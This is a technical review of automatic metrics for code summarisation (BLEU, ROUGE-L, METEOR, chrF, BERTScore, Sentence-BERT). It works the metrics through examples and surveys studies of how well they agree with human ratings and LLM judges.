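It is no longer safe to assume that a summary closer to the reference is better, as it usually was when models wrote worse than programmers. Petrachini and colleagues sampled 1,000 functions and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rank the developer's docstring against two summaries by a single other model. If all three were equally good, the docstring would come first a third of the time. It came first in just over half of the rankings against GPT-4o-mini, 42% to 47% against DeepSeek v3.2, and fewer than 10% against Gemini 3 Flash. In a study by Crupi and colleagues, human raters also gave developers' comments lower marks than GPT-4's.

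Suppose the docstring of `get_min` were only "Return the smallest element." A model that wrote exactly that would get full marks. A better model might write "Return the smallest element, or None if the heap is empty", which adds important information for the caller. Only four of this summary's eleven words match the reference, so it would get a much lower score on a metric based on the share of matching words. If the reference is "description of the method", every real summary would score badly. A model's score can therefore fall as its summaries improve, and a researcher who trains a model to raise the score may be teaching it to leave out useful information.

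The figures for Gemini need some caution. Petrachini and colleagues told the judge to treat the function's body as the main evidence and to penalise claims that the code doesn't support. These instructions make sense for catching invented details, but they also count against a docstring that records something only its author knew. To check the judge against human opinion, two of the researchers ranked only 20 sets of descriptions, and they agreed little with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.11). Still, the same judge rated the docstrings much more favourably when comparing them with GPT-4o-mini's descriptions, so its instructions alone can't explain the result for Gemini.

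### What developers know, and when to write new references

The case for developers' comments is that they contain knowledge missing from the code, such as why a function exists or what went wrong with an earlier version. For this reason, Petrachini and colleagues use docstrings as a stand-in for the developer's intent. Their rankings give the argument some support, since longer docstrings came first more often. The models' summaries were typically about six times as long as the docstrings, so a general preference for long text doesn't explain this result. In one case, a docstring ranked first because it correctly noted that the function does nothing under a certain condition, which both generated summaries missed.

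But the usual pipeline discards much of this knowledge. Python's conventions put a one-line summary at the top of a docstring and the details below it. CodeSearchNet keeps only the first paragraph, and Funcom keeps one sentence of at most 13 words. The remaining text mostly states what the function does, which a good model can often work out from the code. The argument from intent is therefore much stronger for complete docstrings than for the references in these datasets.

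Researchers can also commission references. Iyer and colleagues did so for 200 of their test snippets, asking people who saw only the code to write two more descriptions of each. Descriptions written this way can't be outdated or mention a purpose that the code doesn't show. They work well for testing whether a model can describe a self-contained piece of code, but poorly for testing whether it can explain a function's role in a larger project, because the annotators know less about that role than the original programmer did. To write references that explain a function's role, annotators need access to the whole project and preferably to its developers. Commissioned references also have to be kept private, or later models will train on them.

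Even careful writers can describe the same code in different words. Iyer and colleagues show two descriptions of the same C# snippet, "Return if the input doesn't contain a particular word in it" and "Lookup a substring in a string using regex". The two share only the words "a" and "in".

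## Scoring a summary by its similarity to a reference

The most common way to score a code summary is to count the words it shares with a reference summary. This looks like a poor method, since two people can describe the same snippet and share only the words "a" and "in". Researchers borrowed it from machine translation, which has the same problem because a sentence has many good translations and a test set contains only a few. The older scores count the words or letters that a summary shares with its reference. Newer ones use a neural network to turn both texts into lists of numbers and then compare the lists.

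The `get_min` function makes a convenient test. Its reference is "Return the smallest element, or None if the heap is empty", which has 11 words. Take three summaries to compare with it, ignoring capitals and punctuation:

- Wrong: "Return the largest element, or None if the heap is empty."
- Partial: "Return the smallest element."
- Paraphrase: "Gives back the minimum item and yields nothing when no items are stored."

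### BLEU

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, wanted a quick substitute for human raters, so that people building translation systems could check the effect of each day's changes. Their score uses n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each n from 1 to 4, find the precision pₙ, the share of the summary's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once. Without that limit, a translation reading "the the the the the the the" would get full marks for single words against "The cat is on the mat". With it, the precision is 2/7.
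2. Take the geometric mean of the four precisions, which means multiplying them and taking the fourth root.
3. Multiply by a brevity penalty, BP. It is 1 if the summary is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the length of the summary and r the length of the reference.

In one line,

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The result lies between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

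The wrong summary of `get_min` matches the reference in 10 of its 11 words. The mismatched word, "largest", appears in two of the ten 2-grams, three of the nine 3-grams and three of the eight 4-grams, so the 1-gram to 4-gram precisions are 10/11, 8/10, 6/9 and 5/8. Their product is 0.303, and the fourth root of that is 0.74. Both texts have 11 words, so the brevity penalty is 1 and BLEU is 0.74.

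The paraphrase has 13 words, and only "the" matches the reference. Its precisions for sequences of one to four words are 1/13, 0, 0 and 0. BLEU multiplies these, so the paraphrase scores 0. The partial summary has a precision of 1 at every length, but it has only 4 words and the reference has 11, so the brevity penalty lowers its score to e^(−1.75), or about 0.17.

The brevity penalty compensates for BLEU's lack of recall, the share of the reference that the summary covers. BLEU measures precision, the share of the summary that appears in the reference, which doesn't show what the summary is missing. Papineni and colleagues avoided recall because they compared each translation with several references at once, and a good translation should use the wording of one reference rather than all of them. That reason rarely applies to code summarisation, where datasets almost always have a single reference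 per function.

BLEU was designed to score whole test sets. Its inventors accepted that it would misjudge individual sentences but expected the errors to cancel out, since every system faces the same references and the references come from translators with different styles. When they used one randomly chosen reference for each text instead of four, the ranking of the three machine systems and two human translators they were comparing stayed the same. But errors cancel only if they affect all systems alike. If one model habitually writes six sentences where another writes one, it has the same disadvantage on every function, and a bigger test set won't remove it.

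### ROUGE-L, METEOR and chrF

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced a family of scores for summaries of ordinary text. The version most common in work on code is ROUGE-L, which uses the longest common subsequence: the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If its length is L, precision P is L divided by the length of the summary, recall R is L divided by the length of the reference, and the usual way to combine them is

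F = 2PR/(P + R)

The longest common subsequence of the wrong summary and the reference is ten words, so P, R and F are all 10/11, or 0.91. For the paraphrase, L is 1, P is 1/13 and R is 1/11, which gives an F of 0.08. The name *ROUGE* begins with "Recall-Oriented", and some papers report only R, so a ROUGE-L value is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is P, R or F.

METEOR takes synonyms into account. As Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, describe it, a program first pairs up words in the two texts. It pairs identical words, then words with the same stem, such as "returns" and "return", and then synonyms listed in WordNet, a large database of English vocabulary. Each word can belong to only one pair. The program then calculates precision and recall from the pairs and combines them with most of the weight on recall:

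Fmean = 10PR/(R + 9P)

Finally, it lowers the score if the matching words are scattered. It groups them into as few chunks as possible, where the words of a chunk are adjacent and in the same order in both texts, and computes

penalty = 0.5 × (chunks/matches)³

METEOR = Fmean × (1 − penalty)

The wrong summary has ten matching words in two chunks, one on either side of "largest". Its Fmean is 0.909 and the penalty is only 0.004, so its METEOR score is 0.91. Without synonym matches, the paraphrase scores 0.04.

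Suppose a generous synonym list pairs "gives" with "return", "minimum" with "smallest", "item" with "element" and "nothing" with "None". Together with "the", there are now five matches in three chunks. METEOR rises sharply to 0.40, but this is still less than half the score of the wrong summary. The list can't help with "no items are stored" and "the heap is empty", because the two phrases express the same fact but don't match word for word. Later versions of METEOR include a table of paraphrases, which helps if the table contains the phrase.

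Banerjee and Lavie tested their score, METEOR, on Chinese-to-English translation. Across systems, its correlation with average human ratings was 0.964, compared with 0.817 for BLEU. Recall of single words, with no synonyms and no penalty, reached 0.941, so most of the improvement over BLEU came from checking what a translation had left out. In a similar test on single Chinese sentences, METEOR's correlation was only 0.331, so even in translation the score was much better for comparing systems than for rating single sentences.

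chrF, which dates from 2015, compares letters instead of words. It finds the precision and recall of character n-grams, usually from one to six letters long, averages each over the six lengths and combines the averages. The common setting counts recall more heavily than precision:

chrF = 5PR/(4P + R)

Two forms of a word, such as "item" and "items", therefore match in part. So do unrelated words, since the same few letters are common in most English sentences.

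The table gives all four scores for the three summaries. The METEOR column uses no synonyms, and chrF ignores spaces.

| Summary of `get_min` | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ("largest") | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Partial | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Paraphrase | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

A programmer would want the paraphrase most, since it is true and complete, and the wrong summary least. All four scores rank the wrong summary highest and the paraphrase lowest. The example is extreme, and summaries in a real test set differ less neatly, but the same arithmetic applies to any summary that gets one decisive word wrong.

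### Comparing vectors instead of words

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network produces for a word or sentence. Networks trained on large amounts of text tend to produce similar vectors for words that people use in similar ways. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

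Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, use such vectors to replace exact word matching. They begin with a translation-style example. Against the reference "people like foreign cars", both BLEU and METEOR give "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars". To calculate BERTScore instead:

1. A language model such as BERT produces a vector for every token (a word or a piece of one) in both texts. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "heap" gets a different vector in a sentence about data structures than in one about laundry.
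2. For each token in the reference, find the most similar token in the summary by cosine. The average of these best similarities is the recall.
3. Do the same from the summary to the reference. That average is the precision.
4. Combine them as F = 2PR/(P + R).

BERTScore has two optional steps. The first gives more weight to tokens that are rare in the references, so that "smallest" counts for more than "the". The second rescales the scores, because raw scores fall in a narrow range. For each language and model, Zhang and colleagues computed the average score b of a million random sentence pairs, then replaced each raw score x with (x − b)/(1 − b). Rescaling doesn't change the order of the summaries, but without it a BERTScore of 0.56 is hard to interpret, since the score for unrelated text differs from model to model.

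BERTScore fixes much of the problem with the paraphrase. "Minimum" can match "smallest" even if no one has listed them as synonyms, and "stored" can get some credit for its similarity to "heap" or "empty". The credit is partial, and the amount depends on the model that supplies the vectors.

It helps much less with the wrong summary. Ten of the eleven words have an exact counterpart in nearly the same context. If each of those matched with a similarity of 1 and "smallest" scored 0, recall would still be 10/11. In practice "smallest" would probably score well above 0, because its best match would be "largest". Models like BERT learn largely by filling in missing words, and either word fits in "return the ___ element". Opposites appear in the same kinds of sentences, next to the same words, so a model trained this way is likely to give them similar vectors. Giving rare words extra weight doesn't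 solve the problem, because it also increases the weight of a match that the model wrongly treats as close.

*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) compares whole sentences. It passes each sentence through BERT, averages the token vectors into one, and compares two sentences by the cosine of their averages. Without further training, this method did worse than an older one that gives each word a fixed vector. Its average rank correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.55 across seven sets of sentence pairs. Training the network further on about a million sentence pairs, which people had labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither, raised the average correlation to 0.75.

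Training Sentence-BERT on data that included contradictions doesn't guarantee that it will separate "smallest" from "largest". During training, a small classifier predicted each pair's label from both sentence vectors and the difference between them. It could learn to recognise a contradiction from a few of the numbers in each vector while the rest stayed similar, keeping the cosine similarity high. Averaging the token vectors also makes the sentences harder to distinguish, because changing one word in eleven replaces one token's vector and only slightly changes the others.

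Word-overlap scores don't distinguish harmless word substitutions from harmful ones. *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (Haque, Eberhart and colleagues, 2022) points out that these scores treat replacing "delete" with "add" the same as replacing it with "remove". Embeddings can place "remove" closer than "add" to "delete". But all three words describe changes to a collection, and a high cosine similarity may mean only that two summaries are about the same subject.

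### One name, several formulas

Two papers that report BLEU may have calculated it differently. For a single short summary, the precision for 4-grams is often zero, which makes the score zero. Many researchers therefore use smoothing, which replaces zero precisions with small positive values. One common method adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of every precision except the one for single words. The paraphrase of `get_min` then has precisions of 1/13, 1/13, 1/12 and 1/11, and its BLEU rises from 0 to 0.08. If the method also adds 1 for single words, the score is 0.10.

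There are also two ways to combine results over a test set. Sentence-level BLEU scores each summary and averages the scores. Corpus-level BLEU, the original method, adds up the matches and the n-grams of all summaries before dividing, so longer summaries count for more and zeros are rare. Consider a test set with just two items, the wrong summary and the paraphrase:

| Calculation | BLEU for the pair |
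|---|---|
| Corpus level, no smoothing | 0.34 |
| Sentence level, no smoothing | 0.37 |
| Sentence level, adding 1 except for single words | 0.42 |

On real data the differences can be much larger. Shi, Wang and colleagues scored the output of five summarisation systems with six variants of BLEU that other researchers had used. One system, Deepcom, scored from 12.14 to 40.18 for the same summaries of the JCSD test set, depending on the variant.

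Part of that range is due to a programming error. In some releases of NLTK, a popular Python toolkit for language processing, the unsmoothed version of BLEU left zero precisions out of the geometric mean instead of returning a score of zero. The 40.18 came from one of those releases. Correcting the error cut another system's score from 51.98 to 26.32. A separate error inflated one of the smoothed variants, and in one release it could produce a precision above 100%. Shi, Wang and colleagues reported this second error, and NLTK adopted their correction. Without the two affected variants, Deepcom's scores still run from 12.14 to 22.26, so the choice of smoothing and averaging can nearly double a result.

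The choice of variant can also change which system scores higher. On the same data, Astattgru scored slightly higher than CODE-NN under the corpus-level variant and lower under the other five. Shi, Wang and colleagues found papers that compared their own scores with scores copied from earlier work, although the code for the two used different formulas.

The score also depends on how a program splits text into tokens. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (Gros, Sezhiyan and colleagues, 2020) compares "calls function foo()" with "uses function foo()". If a program splits the text at spaces, each phrase has three tokens, and the two share one 2-gram and nothing longer. If it treats the brackets as separate tokens, they share three 2-grams, two 3-grams and a 4-gram. Separating the brackets raises the score by more than 15 points on one variant of BLEU and nearly 40 on another, on a scale of 0 to 100.

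To find out which variant to use, Shi, Wang and colleagues asked five experienced developers to rate 300 generated summaries from 0 to 4 for how close each was in meaning to its reference. The raters agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.93). The researchers then computed Kendall's coefficient between each variant's scores and the ratings, for single summaries and for random groups of up to 100.

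| Variant | Single summaries | Groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence level, smoothing that depends on length (BLEU-DC) | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Sentence level, adding 1 except for single words (BLEU-CN) | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sentence level, adding 1 throughout (BLEU-NCS) | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Sentence level, no smoothing (BLEU-DM) | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Corpus level, no smoothing (BLEU-FC) | 0.32 | 0.37 |

BLEU-DC came first in both columns. Corpus-level BLEU did worst on groups, even though BLEU was originally designed as a corpus-level score. This may be partly because the researchers averaged the human ratings with equal weight for each summary, as sentence-level BLEU does.

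The experiment gives a good reason to prefer BLEU-DC to other versions of BLEU, provided it is computed with a corrected release of NLTK. It doesn't show that BLEU-DC measures quality, because the raters were judging similarity to the reference. A summary that repeated an outdated reference comment would deserve a 4.

### What an ordinary score is worth

A BLEU score of 22 means little without knowing what a method with no understanding of code would get. Gros and colleagues tried one. They loaded the training functions of several datasets into a standard search engine, used each test function as a query, and returned the comment of the closest match word for word. The program wrote nothing of its own. They compared it with published results for neural systems:

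| Dataset | Search engine | Neural system |
|---|---|---|
| Deepcom (Java) | 45.6 | 44.6 |
| Docstrings, shorter version (Python) | 32.7 | 32.5 |
| Docstrings, longer version (Python) | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Funcom (Java) | 18.1 | 19.6 |
| CODE-NN (C#) | 7.6 | 20.4 |
| German-to-English news | 2.2 | 42.7 |

Each row uses the variant of BLEU customary for its dataset, so scores can only be compared within a row. Copying a comment found by the search engine worked about as well as a neural network, or better, on four of the five code datasets, but it was useless for translation. Gros and colleagues suspect that copying works better when the data contains more repeated material. The search engine did badly on the CODE-NN data, which comes from Stack Overflow, where the community discourages repeat questions. On a larger version of the Deepcom data, its score ranged from 20.6 to 48.4 across ten ways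 of splitting the data by project, so the choice of split can affect the score more than an improvement in the model does.

In a cruder test, the researchers also drew random pairs of Java methods from the 1,000 largest projects on GitHub and scored one method's comment as if it were a summary of the other. Pairs from different projects had an average BLEU score of about 3. Pairs from the same class averaged about 22 (21.2 to 24.8, depending on the variant of BLEU), even though the methods did different things and the researchers had removed getters, setters and all but one of any group of methods with the same name.

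Google's guide to BLEU, which Shi, Wang and colleagues reproduce, says that a score from 20 to 29 means a translation's gist is clear despite significant grammatical errors. A random comment from the same class scores 22, even though it describes a different method. The guide may be sound for translation, but it doesn't apply to code. The same-class test is easy to run on a new dataset and sets a sensible floor for scores. That floor won't always be 22, because the sample used here differs from the standard benchmarks.

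Comments score so well against one another because programmers write them in similar ways. Gros and colleagues found that word frequencies in comments are distributed much like those in translated news, with a few very common words and many rare ones, but comments repeat three-word phrases such as "returns true if" and "creates a new" far more often. When the researchers replaced the most frequent three-word phrases with random tokens, BLEU fell more for most of the comment datasets than for the news. A system can therefore raise its score by learning a few common openings.

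They looked for a second difference between comments and translation. Similar German sentences should have similar English translations, but similar functions may need quite different comments. For example, changing a plus sign to a multiplication sign and a 0 to a 1 may turn a function that computes a sum into one that computes a factorial. They drew 10,000 random pairs of examples from each dataset and measured how similar the two inputs were and how similar the two outputs were. The rank correlation between the two similarities was 0.70 for translation and never above 0.15 for comments.

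Those figures exclude every pair without measurable overlap in both input and output, which for translation was about three-quarters of the pairs. With all pairs included, the correlation for translation drops to 0.02, lower than for most of the comment datasets. The contrast therefore holds only for texts that already resemble each other, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that comments are repetitive. But a search engine relies on such resemblance, and the weak correlation for code may explain why the comments it copies can score well on average and still describe the wrong function.

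### Long descriptions and short references

Today's models have a different problem with these scores because they write too much. Suppose a model describes `get_min` in 66 words, and its first sentence matches the reference exactly. The other 55 words correctly explain what a heap is and how long the lookup takes. Because each n-gram in the reference can match only once, the extra text can't add any matches. The four precisions are 11/66, 10/65, 9/64 and 8/63, which give a BLEU score of 0.15. ROUGE-L is 0.29, and METEOR is 0.67 because it emphasizes recall, but all three scores are lower than those of the wrong summary.

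Real descriptions seldom contain the reference, so they score lower. In the study of surrounding context by Petrachini and colleagues, models that saw only the function wrote a median of 586 characters, compared with 94 for the developers' docstrings. The summaries' average BLEU was 0.06, single-word ROUGE was 0.25, METEOR was 0.28 and BERTScore, without rescaling, was 0.56. The study's LLM judge seldom ranked a docstring first against Gemini 3 Flash's summaries, at least when Gemini could see the rest of the class or file, even though a BLEU of 0.06 is usually taken to mean that a summary is almost worthless.

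Length also distorts comparisons between models. When the models were given only the function, the median length was 312 characters for Gemini, 586 for GPT-4o-mini and 1,029 for DeepSeek. A score based on precision tends to favour the model with the shortest answers, whether or not those answers describe the code best. BERTScore has a milder form of the same weakness, since every extra sentence adds tokens that may have no close counterpart in the reference. It can also fail less visibly if its underlying model cuts off long inputs, so Petrachini and colleagues chose one with a large input limit.

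Some of the penalty for length is deserved, because readers want summaries to be short. The judge in the same study cited wordiness or redundancy in 54% of its explanations. But BLEU lowers the score by the same amount for 55 words of useful detail as for 55 words of padding. Asking every model for a single sentence makes the comparison fairer, but it then tests only how well the models write single-sentence summaries.

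### Languages with rich word forms

A word in a summary can fail to match the reference because its ending is different, as in the earlier example of the Turkish forms of "file". BLEU makes this problem worse because a changed word breaks every n-gram that contains it. Turkish sentences also tend to have fewer words than English ones, because Turkish often uses endings where English uses separate words. In a five-word sentence, one mismatch in the second, third or fourth position leaves no matching 4-gram, so unsmoothed BLEU is zero.

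chrF was a response to this problem, among others. The two forms, "dosyayı" and "dosyadan", share the letters "dosya", and with the settings above, chrF for the pair is 0.45. That makes it a better choice than BLEU for summaries in such languages, and it needs no dictionary or grammar tools. METEOR could in principle manage the same with stems and synonyms, but according to Zhang and colleagues its full set of resources covered only five languages, with partial support for eleven more. BERT's vectors were available for 104, although their quality probably varies with how much text the model saw in each language.

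None of this helps a metric detect opposites. The Turkish words for "smallest" and "largest", "en küçük" and "en büyük", share a word and several letters, so a summary of `get_min` that wrongly says "largest" would score well on chrF in Turkish too.

### Where similarity scores are still useful

The clearest advantage is speed. A laptop can compute BLEU for a large test set in far less time than a person needs to rate a few dozen summaries. The embedding scores need only a little more computation. Once Sentence-BERT has turned each text into a vector, comparing vectors takes almost no time. Reimers and Gurevych used it to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences in about 5 seconds. The same search would have taken about 65 hours with BERT processing every pair together.

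The scores are also repeatable. BLEU always gives the same score for the same texts, tokens and software version. BERTScore and Sentence-BERT are repeatable too if researchers name the exact model and keep a copy. An LLM judge available only through a company's service, however, may change or disappear.

There are also years of published results to compare with. Someone with a new way of summarising Java can run it on Funcom and see whether it beats Astattgru's BLEU score of 19.6, as long as the split, the tokens and the variant of BLEU are the same. Published comparisons have often failed to meet this condition. Researchers can make it easier to meet by publishing the generated summaries along with the scores, so that others can recompute the scores with any formula.

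BLEU is most reliable for comparing successive versions of one system, which is close to the use Papineni and colleagues had in mind. If the length and style of the output stay the same, many of the errors described here affect both versions about equally, so a sudden drop in BLEU is a good reason to look at the summaries. A small rise is harder to interpret, since the new version may only have learned to begin more sentences with "returns true if".

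## Whether similarity scores agree with human ratings

Two studies of Java provide much of the evidence on whether people judge summaries with higher similarity scores to be better. In *Reassessing Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Code Summarization Tasks*, Roy, Fakhoury and Arnaoudova (2021) examined how far apart two systems' scores must be before people see a difference in quality. Haque and colleagues examined how closely scores follow people's opinions of individual summaries.

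### How a rating study works

The most important choice is what the raters see. Raters who see a generated summary next to its reference can judge how similar the two are, as the five developers did in the comparison of BLEU variants. To judge a summary's quality, they can look at it alongside the code. If they also see the reference, it may influence their opinion of the generated summary.

Haque and colleagues collected ratings of quality and similarity separately. Each participant first saw a Java method with one summary, either the reference or a generated one. The participant used a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" to say whether the summary was accurate, whether it lacked important information and whether it contained a lot of unnecessary information. The participant then saw the other summary and answered a fourth question about whether the two were similar.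 The survey software chose at random which summary came first, so half of the participants judged the quality of each.

The 30 participants were professional Java programmers with an average of 9.3 years' experience, hired through the freelancing site Upwork at $60 an hour. Each rated summaries for all 210 methods, which took about three and a half hours. Evaluating a single system therefore cost roughly $6,300 in pay.

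Roy and colleagues surveyed more people and asked each to do less. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (Mastropaolo and Di Penta, 2023) describes the survey and reuses its ratings. Each participant received six methods with six summaries apiece, five from different systems and one by the original developer, and wasn't told who or what had written each. They rated each summary's conciseness, fluency and content adequacy, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 100. Not all 226 participants finished, so the survey produced 6,253 evaluations out of a possible 8,136.

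| | Roy and colleagues | Haque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 226 researchers and practitioners | 30 professional programmers |
| Java methods | 383 | 210 |
| Systems | Five | One |
| Summaries rated | 2,292 | 420 |
| Quality ratings per summary | 2.73 on average | About 15 |
| Similarity ratings per pair | None | 30 |

Raters inevitably disagree on some cases. Researchers can have them discuss those cases until they agree, discard the cases, or average the ratings. Haque and colleagues averaged the ratings rather than force agreement, because they regard many such differences as legitimate differences of opinion. When they compared pairs of participants, the two gave the same similarity rating 46% of the time, differed by one step 42% of the time, and differed by two or three steps the rest of the time. Averaging is reasonable when 15 or 30 people rate each item, since one unusual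 opinion then has little effect on the result.

### Similarity and quality

For single summaries, Haque and colleagues found these Spearman correlations between the scores and the average ratings:

| Score | Similarity | Accuracy | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| METEOR | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
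| ROUGE-L | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| People's own similarity ratings | | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

All the scores measured similarity well, as they were designed to, but they did much worse on quality. This is because even people's own ratings of similarity, shown in the last row, had a correlation of only 0.55 with accuracy. Sentence-BERT almost reached that level, so the scores here are limited mainly by the references, and a better measure of similarity to them would probably add little.

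Participants didn't think highly of those references. On a scale where 1 is best and 4 is worst, they gave the developers' comments an average of 3.05 for accuracy, compared with 2.64 for the generated summaries. The developers' comments did better on completeness, at 2.47 against 2.85. One method in the study is named `buildSpatialQueryString`. The system described it as "build a query from the given string", which does little more than rephrase the name. The developer's comment added that the query was spatial and used the syntax of a plugin for Solr, a search program. Participants rated the comment as more complete but less accurate. They may have marked it down partly because they couldn't confirm the detail about the plugin from the method alone.

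Robinson and Kummerfeld later divided the summaries in this dataset by the quality of their references. Similarity scores agreed with adequacy ratings about equally well when the references were medium or good, but much less well when they were poor.

Haque and colleagues recommend using the cosine similarity of Sentence-BERT vectors to score individual summaries. They also recommend reporting corpus-level BLEU, so that new results can be compared with old ones, and adding human ratings of accuracy, completeness and conciseness where possible. Six of the ten papers from 2024 that Robinson and Kummerfeld looked at still used only word-overlap scores.

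The advantage of embeddings over the best overlap score is also less certain than it looks in the table. When Robinson and Kummerfeld recalculated the correlations with the same similarity ratings, they got 0.76 for Sentence-BERT and 0.75 for METEOR. BLEU fell to 0.55 and ROUGE-L to 0.47, far below the 0.80 in the original study. Since the ratings were the same, the difference between the studies presumably comes from how the two teams prepared the text and calculated the scores. A newer embedding model, voyage-code-3, reached 0.81, but its lead over METEOR wasn't statistically significant.

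### How big a difference between systems has to be

Haque and colleagues tested a single system, so their results can't show whether a score ranks different systems correctly. Roy and colleagues tested five systems, but these form only ten pairs, too few to determine how large a difference in score has to be to be meaningful. Having people rate the output of dozens more systems would have been far too expensive.

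They solved this by building synthetic systems out of the ratings they already had. Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, who borrowed the method for a study of generated code, explain how it works:

1. Take all the summaries from one of the five systems.
2. Replace a small share of them, such as 1%, with summaries of the same methods that other systems wrote and people rated higher. The result is a slightly better system. Replacing them with lower-rated summaries produces a slightly worse one.
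3. Repeat this with different shares and starting systems. Roy and colleagues selected 100 synthetic systems and added the five real ones, which makes 5,460 possible pairs.
4. For every pair, test whether the difference in score is statistically significant, and do the same for the difference in people's overall marks.
5. Group the pairs by the size of the difference in score, and count how often the two tests disagree.

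A similarity score can disagree with human ratings by showing a significant difference where the ratings show none, or by missing a difference that the ratings show.

On a scale of 0 to 100, differences of less than 1.5 points were not statistically significant for any of the scores, regardless of the human ratings. Differences of less than two points were not reliable evidence of better summaries. Between two and five points, METEOR and chrF became highly reliable, and BERTScore also did well. Corpus-level BLEU remained unreliable and, at every size of difference, had the highest rate of false alarms, which are significant differences in score that the human ratings didn't support.

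A one-point gain in BLEU on a test set like this therefore shows very little. The two-point threshold doesn't apply to every test set, though. When Evtikhiev and Sokolov applied the method to programs written by models, they needed a difference of at least five points on a set of mostly one-line Python programs and two points on a set of longer, very uniform ones. A larger test set can make a tiny difference statistically significant, but people may still not see an improvement.

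The synthetic systems have a weakness too, because the same ratings determine both which summaries go into a system and whether that system counts as better. If a mediocre summary happened to get generous raters, the system containing it can seem improved when it isn't, and a similarity score that shows no improvement counts as wrong. This probably makes all the scores look somewhat worse than they are.

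### Right on average, wrong on single summaries

A score can rank two systems correctly while being useless for judging any one summary. Suppose systems A and B each summarise four functions, people rate the summaries from 1 to 5, and an automatic score runs from 0 to 100 (the numbers are invented):

| Function | A: rating | A: score | B: rating | B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 40 | 5 | 30 |
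| 2 | 4 | 20 | 3 | 50 |
| 3 | 2 | 30 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 60 |
| Average | 3 | 25 | 4 | 40 |

B has the higher average human rating and the higher average similarity score. For every function, however, people prefer the summary with the lower score. Across the eight summaries, the Pearson correlation between scores and ratings is −0.50.

Real data is less extreme, but scores are still much more reliable for comparing systems than for judging single summaries. METEOR was one of the most reliable scores for comparing systems in the study by Roy and colleagues. When Robinson and Kummerfeld used the same dataset to compare scores with the overall human ratings of single summaries, METEOR's Spearman correlation was only 0.31. The correlation was 0.28 for BLEU, 0.21 for ROUGE-L, 0.36 for Sentence-BERT and 0.43 for voyage-code-3. Scores this poor on single summaries can still be used to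 compare systems because averaging over hundreds of functions cancels out errors in different directions.

Someone choosing between two systems needs only their average scores, but someone who wants to find the bad docstrings in a project, or to train a model by rewarding each good summary, needs the individual scores to be accurate.

### How disagreement between raters limits the correlation

Similarity scores agree weakly with human ratings of single summaries partly because the raters disagree with each other. Crupi and colleagues calculated a Krippendorff's alpha of only about 0.2 for content adequacy in this dataset. An automatic score can't predict which summaries went to a strict rater, so it can't account for all of the variation in the ratings.

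The size of this effect is easy to estimate if the raters' errors are random. The reliability of an average of k ratings is then roughly

reliability = k × alpha / (1 + (k − 1) × alpha)

and a score that measured quality perfectly would have a correlation with that average of about the square root of the reliability. With an alpha of 0.2 and 2.73 ratings per summary, the reliability is 0.41 and its square root is 0.64. So even a perfect score would reach only about 0.64 on these ratings.

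| Alpha | Ratings per summary | Highest correlation to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 2.73 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.96 |

The third row uses the minimum number of ratings that Mathur and colleagues, cited by Evtikhiev and Sokolov, consider necessary for a stable result on a single item. Evtikhiev and Sokolov had only about four ratings for each program, so they didn't compare scores on individual programs. The last row is close to the Java ratings for content adequacy that Crupi and colleagues later collected with written guidelines. Improving the guidelines may therefore cost less than adding raters.

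The same calculation can approximately correct the correlations for noise. For content adequacy, Robinson and Kummerfeld found correlations of 0.27 for BLEU and 0.44 for voyage-code-3. Dividing by 0.64 raises them to 0.42 and 0.69. The order stays the same because noise in the ratings lowers every correlation by the same proportion. Disagreement between raters can therefore explain why all the scores did badly on this dataset, but not why BLEU did worse than the newer embeddings.

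Rating errors affect comparisons of whole systems much less. Each of the five systems received roughly 1,040 evaluations, enough for most random errors to cancel out. Participants were also meant to rate all six summaries of a method, so a strict rater lowered every system's marks by about the same amount.

### What the scores miss

Mastropaolo and Di Penta used the 5,201 evaluations of generated summaries in Roy's dataset to find out which scores add information that the others lack. They started with 40 scores and removed those that the rest could predict, which left ten. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts the human ratings from all ten together.

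Two scores that don't use a reference summary had the strongest relationship with content adequacy. With every score rescaled to match the ratings, from 0 to 5, a one-point rise in SIDE increased the odds of a higher rating by about 63%. The increase was 37% for a simple measure of how many of the summary's words resemble words in the code, and 11% for Sentence-BERT. The version of BLEU that counts only single words had no significant effect. None of the reference-based scores helped to predict fluency.

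SIDE had an advantage in this test because Mastropaolo and Di Penta developed it themselves and trained it on Java comments. All the summaries in the test were of Java methods. On ratings of Python summaries that Gao and colleagues collected, Robinson and Kummerfeld found a correlation of only 0.10 between SIDE and adequacy, compared with 0.44 for METEOR. The success of the simple word count is harder to attribute to such an advantage, since it involves no training.

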